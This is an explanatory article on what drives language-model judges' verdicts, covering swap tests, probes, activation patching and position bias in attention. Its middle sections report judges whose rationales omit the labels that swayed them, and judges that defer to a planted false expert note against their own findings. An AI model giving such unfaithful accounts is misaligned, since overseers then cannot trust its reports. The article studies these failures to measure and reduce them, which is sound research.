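# What drives a language model judge's verdict: evidence from attention, attribution and probing

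## How a language model judge reaches a verdict, and how one can ask why

A language model judge is a language model (a program trained to continue text) used to assess answers. It receives a question with one or two answers and returns a verdict, which is either a preferred answer or a score. Many judges also write a rationale, a short explanation of the verdict. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), compared judges with human raters on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

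Developers use such verdicts mainly to rank models on benchmarks and to create preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Another model then learns from these labels, and the judge's errors pass into it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small model on a judge's labels for answer pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judge's labels were close to chance. The trained model picked the better answer in 46.3% of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 82.5% for the same model trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, another benchmark, the corresponding figures were 90.6% and 96.0%, so the harm varies greatly with the material.

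### Formats of judging

In pairwise judging, the judge is given two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it is given one answer and scores it, often from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution. Pairwise judging picks up small differences, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models being evaluated. Pointwise judging scales better, though Zheng and colleagues expected its absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The formats also differ in which cues can affect the verdict. A cue is a feature that should not affect it, such as answer order, a source label or length. Answer order, for example, cannot affect a pointwise verdict because the judge is given only one answer.

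The 2023 pairwise prompt instructs the model to "act as an impartial judge", compare the answers in a short explanation, and then print A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. A variant for mathematics adds an instruction to solve the problem before grading. On ten mathematics questions, each run in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 runs with the default prompt and in 6 with the variant. The number fell to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand without seeing the answers.

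Other prompts ask for the letter first and the reasons afterwards. What difference this makes depends on how a model computes its next word.

### From the prompt to the letter

A pairwise prompt might contain an instruction, a question, answer A, answer B and a request for one letter. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers, often a few dozen. The numbers the model computes at each layer for each token are called the model's activations.

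Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel, assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and the tokens before it, and brings a weighted mix of their content to the current token. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. The running total is the residual stream. In their survey of methods for studying the insides of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

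$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that enters the first layer, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each component added to it.

The judge produces its verdict letter from the vector at the last token before that letter. After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts this vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If we consider only "A" and "B", the probability of "A" depends on the difference between their logits. With $z_A = 12.1$ and $z_B = 11.0$, it is $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, or about 0.75. Mukherjee and Sitaram read verdicts directly from these logits, which show how strongly the judge favors one letter over the other. Most experiments inside judges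 need a graded measure like this, which the printed letter doesn't provide.

Such a model processes text in one direction, so tokens in answer B can draw on answer A, but not the reverse. Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges favour one position because of this asymmetry or their training data, but left the question open.

A language model judge attends only to earlier tokens, so its rationale can affect the verdict only if the rationale comes first. Even then, attention at the verdict token can also draw on the answers, their labels and their order, so something the rationale doesn't mention may decide the verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model writes its rationale with the verdict already in its context.

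### Reading the rationale, swapping the answers, looking inside

Reading the rationale is the easiest way to ask why a judge preferred one answer, and it works even when the developer keeps the model's weights private. But the rationale is informative only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that determined the verdict. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. Each time, it explained that this answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics. Each rationale looks sensible on its own, but neither mentions order. The next section examines such omissions.

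A swap test exposed the problem. It runs the judge again with the order of the answers or their labels exchanged, to see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a researcher runs a judge on 100 pairs in both orders. In 70 pairs the judge prefers the same answer both times, and in the other 30 its preference changes, which is called a position flip. Suppose the judge chose whichever answer came first in 24 of the flips and whichever came second in 6. The first position then won 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 runs, or 59%, which understates how often the order changed the judge's preference. If the 30 flips had split evenly, each position would have won 100 times, and a simple count of wins would have shown no bias.

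Some of those flips may be noise, since a judge that samples its output can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. A careful swap test therefore also repeats the unchanged prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how consistent verdicts were both under repetition and under swapping, for 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. They concluded that chance does not explain position bias. The size of the bias varied with the judge and the task, and depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers.

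Zheng and colleagues made the first measurements, though the models they tested are now out of date. To test the effect of position, they had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of 80 questions, then swapped the order of the answers. This is a hard test because the answers were so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart. To test the effect of length, they took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which added words but no information. To test for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text beyond what quality justifies, they compared each judge's win rates with those from human raters.

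| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first position | Preferred the padded list | Win rate for its own answers, compared with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% | 10% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% | not higher |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% | 25% higher |

The figures for position and length are much more reliable than those for self-preference. The researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference because judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and because an answer could not be rewritten in another model's style while holding its quality constant. However, when the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2% and its preference for the first position fell from 75.0% to 11.2%. Much of the apparent position effect was therefore a preference for the name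 "Assistant A". A test that swaps the answers but leaves the names in place cannot separate the two effects.

As a remedy, the same study counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. In the example above, this leaves 70 comparisons with a winner and 30 ties.

Researchers can test other cues in the same way, by changing one feature of the prompt and comparing the verdicts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests twelve biases this way, for instance by adding an invented book citation to an answer, or a statement that 90% of people believe one answer is better. The change must not affect whether the answer is correct, but it must be large enough that it could affect the verdict. Swapping two labels meets these conditions almost perfectly. Lengthening an answer meets them less well, because the longer version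 is a different text, and something other than its length may have changed the verdict.

A swap test shows that a verdict depends on a cue, but not how the cue affects the verdict. Unless the researcher records probabilities, the test can also miss a cue that lowers the probability of "A" from 0.95 to 0.70, because the verdict is still "A". To learn how a cue affects the verdict, researchers have to examine the model's activations. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

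### Tools for looking inside

Some tools only read activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as which answer is longer, from the activations at one layer and token. In the linear form that Barez and colleagues give, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for example a probability. The judge itself stays unchanged.

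The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a middle layer's output, as if that layer were the last, to show whether the output already favours "A" or "B". Middle layers may hold information in a form that the matrix decodes poorly, so an unclear reading does not mean that the verdict is still undetermined.

Attribution assigns each input token or model component a share of the output without removing it. Many methods compute this share from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a value changed slightly. Some researchers use attention weights instead. Methods can disagree about the same input, and a component's share can differ widely from the effect of removing that component. A later section reports measurements of this difference in judges.

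Other tools change the computation and watch the verdict. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a clean prompt attributes answer A to an expert and a corrupted prompt attributes it to a novice, with everything else equal. The researcher runs both, then runs the corrupted prompt again while overwriting the activations at one layer with those from the clean run. With $M$ for the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", the normalised patching effect is

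$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If $M$ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so the copied activations restored half of the difference that the label made. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses this ratio with logits because they vary more smoothly than probabilities. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when a patch pushes the output beyond its value in the corrupted or clean run.

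The result of activation patching can depend on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore a behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break it. If two components each carry the label's full effect, denoising either one restores the verdict, but noising only one may leave the verdict unchanged.

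*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted prompts that resemble ordinary ones, and swapping a label produces such a prompt. Whole answers are harder to swap because they differ in length. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during training, uses a preferred answer as the clean text and a rejected one as the corrupted text. It copies activations only up to the length of the shorter answer.

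Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. The researcher may set a head's output to zero or to its average, or remove the part of the residual stream that lies along a probe's direction. Setting values to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and this alone may change the verdict. An unchanged verdict is ambiguous too, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

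Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output one way:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The researcher often computes $v$ by averaging the activations over each of two sets of prompts, such as prompts with and without an expert label, and subtracting one average from the other. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If the intervention changes the verdict, the direction can affect it, though perhaps through pathways that ordinary prompts don't activate.

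### Decodability, causal influence and causal use

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easily confused. Decodability means a property can be read from the activations, which a probe can establish. Causal influence means editing the activations changes the verdict, which patching, ablation or steering can establish. Causal use means the judge relied on the information when it formed its verdict.

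Suppose prompts include the name of the company whose model wrote each answer, and a probe predicts from the judge's activations, with 98% accuracy, which answer has the better-known name. If a researcher swaps the names in 200 prompts and neither the judge's chosen letter nor the probability of "A" changes, the judge did not use the names in those prompts. Perhaps its activations encoded them because a model trained to continue text has to keep track of who wrote what. Barez and colleagues call information "leftover" when a model computes it at one stage and no later stage uses it.

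The same judge might still change its verdict if the researcher steered along the probe's direction with a vector many times larger than any difference the names produce. The direction would then influence the verdict even though the judge does not normally use it. To show use, the researcher needs to test changes no larger than those that real inputs produce, and to link them to the input. Exchanging the names should change the verdict, copying back only the activations that encode the names should restore it, and copying back other directions of the same size should not.

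Researchers disagree about how much changing a model's activations proves. Barez and colleagues hold that a model uses the information a probe reads if patching that part of the activations shifts the output towards the property. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges and often changed the verdict, but they claimed only to have shown influence and left open whether the judges use the information. Their caution seems right for a large edit. It is harder to justify when a small patch undoes exactly the change that a swapped label caused, although a parallel pathway could still have carried part of the effect in the original run.

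### Control tasks for probes

Decodability is the weakest of these claims, and even it can be misleading. A judge may have 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each token, while a researcher has 300 labelled pairs. With more numbers than pairs, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out pairs removes most of this problem, but a powerful probe can still learn to do the task itself from whatever information the activations contain about the input.

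In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels, which a probe can do only by memorising which word gets which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a difference of 26.0 points, which Hewitt and Liang called the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it can memorise random labels almost as well.

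The usual control when probing judges is to shuffle the labels across answer pairs and retrain the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for a probe that predicts which answer people prefer. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe was right in 68.6% of cases. With shuffled labels it was right in 50.7%, which is about chance, so it could not have reached its original score with arbitrary labels.

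Shuffling all the labels does not rule out a confound, a second property that tends to accompany the first. If the better answer is usually the longer one, a probe for quality may be detecting length, and a full shuffle removes the labels' relation to both. Shuffling within groups addresses this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such a control for probes that predict, from a model's state at some point in its reasoning, whether the model will solve a problem. Such a probe could score well by detecting how far into the reasoning the state occurs, so the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes still had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case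 above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For a judge, the same control would shuffle labels only among pairs in which, for example, the first answer is longer.

A probe's control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a random-label task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. A probe may therefore look more selective at one layer of a judge than at another because the second layer makes individual inputs easier to recognise, not because it holds less of the property being probed.

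## Rationales that leave out the label that moved the verdict

In the business-etiquette example, GPT-4 gave a sensible reason for its verdict but didn't mention answer order, even though the verdict depended on it. To find out how common such omissions are, researchers label two answers, swap the labels, and check whether the judge's rationales mention the labels. This test uses only the judge's input and output.

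### Exchanging labels on fixed answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations that Reddit users wrote for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added two sentences that gave each answer an invented origin or date, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". They then swapped the labels without moving the answers. The judge gave the number of the answer it judged better, then a brief reason.

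Their measure is the verdict shift rate. If $p_1(a,b)$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the first answer when that answer has label $a$ and the other has label $b$, the reported rate is

$$\text{VSR} = p_1(a,b) - p_1(b,a)$$

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer in 42 pairs, a shift of 30 percentage points towards "new". The other shifts, in percentage points towards the label named first, were as follows.

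| Labels exchanged | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini-2.5-Flash, ELI5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New / old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human / unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human / LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM / unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An "expert" label had more effect than a "human" one. Against an unknown source, it shifted GPT-4o's ELI5 verdicts by 18 points. The rationales gave reasons such as clarity, fluency or completeness, but never mentioned a label in any of the 34 conditions, each with 100 judgments.

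The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but its formula gives a net difference, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. Selection rates of 72% and 42% could come from anywhere between 30 and 86 flips in 100 pairs, so the formula gives only the minimum. Small shifts are also imprecise, since a 4-point shift is a net change of four pairs, which chance could produce. GPT-4o's preference for new answers is well supported, but the ranking of "LLM" above "unknown" rests on differences of 4 or 5 points.

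### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for new and old labels are the same in both papers (30 and 16 points), so they should not count as two independent findings.

The second measure is the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label, averaged over both ways of assigning it. A low rate is not a fault in itself, because a judge need not mention a label that had no effect. But when a verdict flips, only the labels have changed, so at least one of the two verdicts depended on them. If the judge mentioned the label in at least one rationale of every such pair, its acknowledgement rate would be at least half its verdict shift rate. The table gives both rates for LitBench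 as percentages, with the shift rate first.

| Judge | New / old | Human / LLM | Educated / uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16; 0 | 16; 0 | 8; 1.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9; 1 | 7; 0 | 19; 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31; 0 | 45; 1.5 | 35; 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29; 5 | 25; 0 | 74; 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71; 0 | 25; 0 | 65; 1.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 14; 0 | 11; 0 | 46; 5.5 |

In all 18 combinations, the acknowledgement rate is less than half the shift. The gap is widest for Claude-3-Haiku. Swapping the dates changed its preferred story in at least 71 of 100 pairs, and none of its rationales mentioned a date.

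On ELI5, two judges often named the label. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned the date in 57% and education in 76%. The date shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. The other four judges never mentioned the date, though it shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points and Llama's by 37. They mentioned education in 2.5% to 7% of rationales. Across all labels and judges, an average of about 10% of rationales acknowledged the label on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench, although the average absolute shift was larger on LitBench, at 23 points compared with 18.

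Mentioning a label does not show that it affected the verdict either. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of rationales and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and −3 points. On LitBench, age labels shifted Claude-3-Haiku's verdicts 29 points towards stories by "old" authors and Qwen's 20 points, but no judge mentioned age. No judge mentioned gender on either dataset, and the shifts for gender labels ranged from −6 to 4 points. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels, but their measure supports only the narrower claim that the labels did not favour one gender on average, because flips in opposite directions would cancel.

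### Cues that appear in the rationale

The format of these tests may lead the judge to leave out the label. The judge is instructed to consider correctness and clarity and to give only a brief reason, which it writes after choosing. A judge that reasons at length before choosing might be more likely to mention the label.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it labels a response safe or unsafe. They added a sentence about consequences to the prompt, such as a statement that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users. With that sentence, the judge called 23.3% of one set of borderline-harmful responses unsafe, compared with 33.1% without it. This was the largest shift on the study's two safety benchmarks, where most were only a few points. A keyword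 search of 4,560 reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences. The exact zero is suspicious because the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful text, whatever the prompt contains. The search may have missed part of the reasoning, so its result deserves less weight than the shift in verdicts.

Other cues do appear in rationales. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source titles and citation markers to one of two answers with the same content. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Whenever the cited answer won, the rationale mentioned sources or citations, but so did 96.5% of GPT-5.5's rationales for ties and 40.1% of Claude's. Zhao and colleagues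 therefore distinguish perceiving a cue from using it, since a judge may mention citations without favoring the cited answer.

Judges may mention a cue more often when it could pass as a good reason. A citation suggests that an answer can be checked, and a recent date suggests that a factual explanation is up to date, but neither is much of a reason to prefer one story to another. The frequent mentions of ethnicity don't fit this explanation.

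A cue that recommends a verdict outright can leave an even clearer trace in the judge's written record. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent completed a task. They added a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite of the judge's usual verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. A second model compared runs with and without the note. It classified 67% of these flips by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, as cases in which the judge investigated, wrote the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Someone who reads the full record can catch this failure because the verdict contradicts the judge's own conclusion. The word "new" beside an answer can sway a judge without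 producing such a contradiction, since it doesn't recommend a verdict.

### How far the explanation changes when the verdict does not

A label may also alter the rationale without altering the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to measure this with five open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, each judge compared two paraphrased summaries that the same language model had written. The labels attributed one summary to a language model ("LLM") and the other to a traditional extractive system, which builds a summary from sentences in the source. There were five conditions:

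- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the nominally correct labels, although for paraphrases one of them is false because a language model wrote both summaries.
- **Flip:** the same labels exchanged.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information about quality.
- **Reveal-after:** a verdict under flipped labels, after which the judge learns the "true" ones and can revise it.

To measure explanation drift at a constant verdict, the researchers took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and computed

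$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of explanations $x$ and $y$. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Tapwal and colleagues report an average drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 and interpret it as substantial rewriting. By their formula, this means a cosine of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would make the two explanations less similar than unrelated texts usually are. That is hard to believe of two short justifications for the same verdict on the same summaries. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18 for the ordinary prompt. The larger figures may come from a different calculation, and their size is unreliable. Drift was also about as high with placebo badges as with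 labels of origin, so any change to the prompt might cause much of the same rewording.

A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its meaning is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to one of the other label, and 0.5 if it is closer to neither. The highest average was about 0.43, for Mistral-7B. An average below 0.5 means that more explanations were closer to the other label than to the favoured one, so the scores do not show that explanations generally followed the favoured label.

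The verdicts are also difficult to interpret. With the ordinary prompt, the judges chose summary 1, the one labelled "LLM" in the truth condition, this many times in 1,000:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

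The judges favoured summary 1 under both label assignments. If they had followed the label, exchanging it should have pushed their choices towards summary 2. The difference between truth and flip, which corresponds to the verdict shift rate above, is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. The presence of labels clearly mattered, and much more than their content did.

Even so, the judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the reveal-after condition. Mistral chose summary 1 every time, whichever way the labels were assigned, yet changed 76% of its verdicts when told that the labels had been wrong. Perhaps it was responding to the correction itself. A control that repeated the same labels in the second step would help test this.

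*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) offers firmer evidence on how rationales change. Fourteen models compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in many styles, with imitations by language models. Each model chose the passage that better matched a given style and then explained its choice, once with the passages correctly labeled as human or AI and once with the labels reversed. This produced 5,846 pairs of rationales about identical texts. For each criterion in a rationale, such as naturalness or fit with the genre, three language models coded which passage it supported.

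The choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. At least one criterion switched sides in 96% of the cases where the choice changed, compared with about 1% where it did not. In a related experiment with a Cockney exercise, judges chose the AI version in 9 of 39 runs when it was labelled as AI-generated and in 35 of 39 when it was labelled as human. Judges praised the phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were correct, but one called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed.

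A rationale has to support the choice that precedes it, so its criteria inevitably depend somewhat on that choice. But these rationales leave out the label and also give opposite accounts of the same prose. When the verdict held, the judges rarely switched the passage that a criterion supported, however much the wording changed. A measure of drift based on overall similarity can't distinguish a change in wording from a switch in the passage a criterion supports.

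### Making the judge write its evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support them. It may not state a preference at this stage. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, which it can no longer change, and the totals determine the verdict.

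With this protocol, the labels hardly affected the verdicts. Gemma chose summary 1 in 39 of 1,000 cases and summary 2 in 36 under the truth labels, and in 39 and 38 under the flipped labels. The share of verdicts revised after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%. A prompt that only listed the four criteria did not have this effect. Zephyr still preferred summary 1 by 805 to 67 under the truth labels and by 820 to 57 under the flipped labels.

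Most of the stability comes from ties. Even without labels, the evidence-first protocol produced ties in 82% to 94% of cases, while the ordinary prompt produced none. A tie is usually right for these summaries, since two human annotators found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs. But a useless judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels.

Zhao and colleagues show why a remedy also needs testing on answers that differ in quality. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one without citations had more complete reasoning. Two annotators agreed on this in 91 pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer every time. With a strict instruction to ignore citations, style and differences in supporting detail, it chose the better answer in 2% of comparisons and returned a tie in the rest. A two-step procedure that converted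 both answers into records without citations and then compared the records raised the 2% to 99%. The first step may have done some of the judging, since it also noted missing support.

This procedure removes the cue before the comparison. The prompt for Proof-Before-Preference leaves the labels beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a label could still influence what the judge treats as evidence.

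Limiting a judge to evidence it has already written down can also make it worse. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 1,500 comparisons with known human preferences. In one version, the judge wrote down its evidence and gave a verdict in a single call. In the other, a second call gave the verdict from the written evidence alone, without the original answers. The second version lowered agreement with the human preferences from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5, and raised the share of position flips by 9.5 and 8.0 points. Asking for evidence in a single call did no measurable harm compared with ordinary judging. Singh suggests that the written record loses distinctions that the final call cannot recover, but the experiment cannot separate this loss from the effects of the extra call.

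### What exchanging labels cannot show

*Biases in the Blind Spot* calls a bias "unverbalized" when a factor influences a decision but is not cited as a reason. The label experiments establish such biases across sets of verdicts, but don't show how the label acted. In the studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judge gave its rationale after its choice, so the label cannot have influenced the choice through the rationale. At least two explanations remain. The label may have pushed the judge directly towards one answer, and the judge then produced reasons to fit. Or the label may have changed how the judge assessed the answers, so that it rated the one marked "new" as clearer. In the second case, "clearer" would accurately report the judge's assessment, and the rationale would omit only what had distorted it. Both explanations predict the same outputs, including the reversed criteria that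 Haverals and Martin found.

The label's position limits how it can affect the verdict. In the published template for the ELI5 tests, both labels follow both answers. A model that processes text from left to right computes the activations at the answers' tokens before it reaches the labels, so the labels can affect only how later tokens use those activations. Tapwal and colleagues put each label before its summary, where it could affect the activations at every token of that summary. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether it did, as some have done for labels that state an answer's source. If the rationale comes before the verdict, they also have to separate the label's effect through the rationale from its direct effect on the verdict.

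The tests also reveal little about a single verdict that stays the same. A label can change the probability of "A" without changing the printed letter, so when a rationale omits the date, readers can't tell from the output whether the date had any influence. Gupta and colleagues note that they could not measure such changes in confidence because they had no access to logits.

Swapping the labels can also miss an effect that is the same under both assignments. Mistral chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 cases without labels and in all 1,000 with them, whichever summary had which label. The swap alone would suggest that the labels had no effect, and only the run without labels shows that they changed hundreds of verdicts.

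## How answer order enters the judge through attention

Swapping two answers changes the order of the judge's input but not the words. If the judge's preference also changes, the cause must be a part of the model's computation that depends on token order, and the usual architecture has only two such parts.

### The causal mask and the position encoding

An attention head turns each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The token at position $i$ puts this weight on the token at position $j$:

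$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{i-j}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. The causal mask limits this sum to the current and earlier positions. The rotary encoding, the most popular of several position encoding schemes, enters through $R_{i-j}$, a rotation whose angles are proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

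In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced position bias to the attention mask and the position encoding by ruling out the model's other components. MLPs, normalisation and the maps that produce queries, keys and values all treat a token's vector the same way wherever the token appears.

Suppose a prompt has instructions, then answer X with 200 tokens, answer Y with 300, and a closing request of 20. Y's tokens can attend to X's, but not the reverse. The last token of the prompt is 320 tokens from the end of X and 20 from the end of Y. If the answers trade places, X's tokens can attend to Y's instead, and the last token is 20 tokens from the end of X and 220 from the end of Y. Removing the position encoding would not be enough to remove the order effect, because a model can reconstruct the input order from the causal mask alone, as proved in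 earlier work cited by *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025).

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed how these effects add up over many layers, using a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or residual stream. Suppose there are three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector draws equally on all three. After two layers, it draws 61% on the first token, 28% on the second and 11% on the third, because the second token's vector already contains material from the first. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, though a real model need not come close to that limit. Rotary encoding works against this trend because it tends to weaken attention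 over long distances.

The architecture explains how answer order can affect a judge's verdict, but not which answer benefits. It doesn't imply that judges should prefer the first answer, because the earliest tokens in a judge's prompt belong to the instructions, and an answer may draw attention for containing an obvious mistake.

Measurements show that some judges favor the first position and others the second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the judges chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 of the 908 comparisons that showed an order effect, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but it suggests that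 the same model can favor different positions on different material.

### Letting both answers attend to each other

Wang and colleagues designed a correction that removes both sources of order dependence without any training. They call it PINE, for position-invariant inference.

PINE changes the mask so that tokens in each answer can attend to the whole of the other answer. Within an answer, each token still attends only to earlier ones, since otherwise the model would lose the word order.

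PINE also reassigns position numbers without moving the text. During training, a token attends only to positions at or before its own, so PINE gives the later positions to whichever answer is attending. In the example above, when a token of X attends, Y has positions 101 to 400 and X has 401 to 600. When a token of Y attends, X has positions 101 to 300 and Y has 301 to 600.

Tokens after the answers, including the one that produces the verdict, need a rule for which answer counts as nearer. PINE gives the nearer positions to the answer with the higher importance score. For a token $t$ and an answer $D$ with $|D|$ tokens, the score is

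$$I(t, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{j \in D} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

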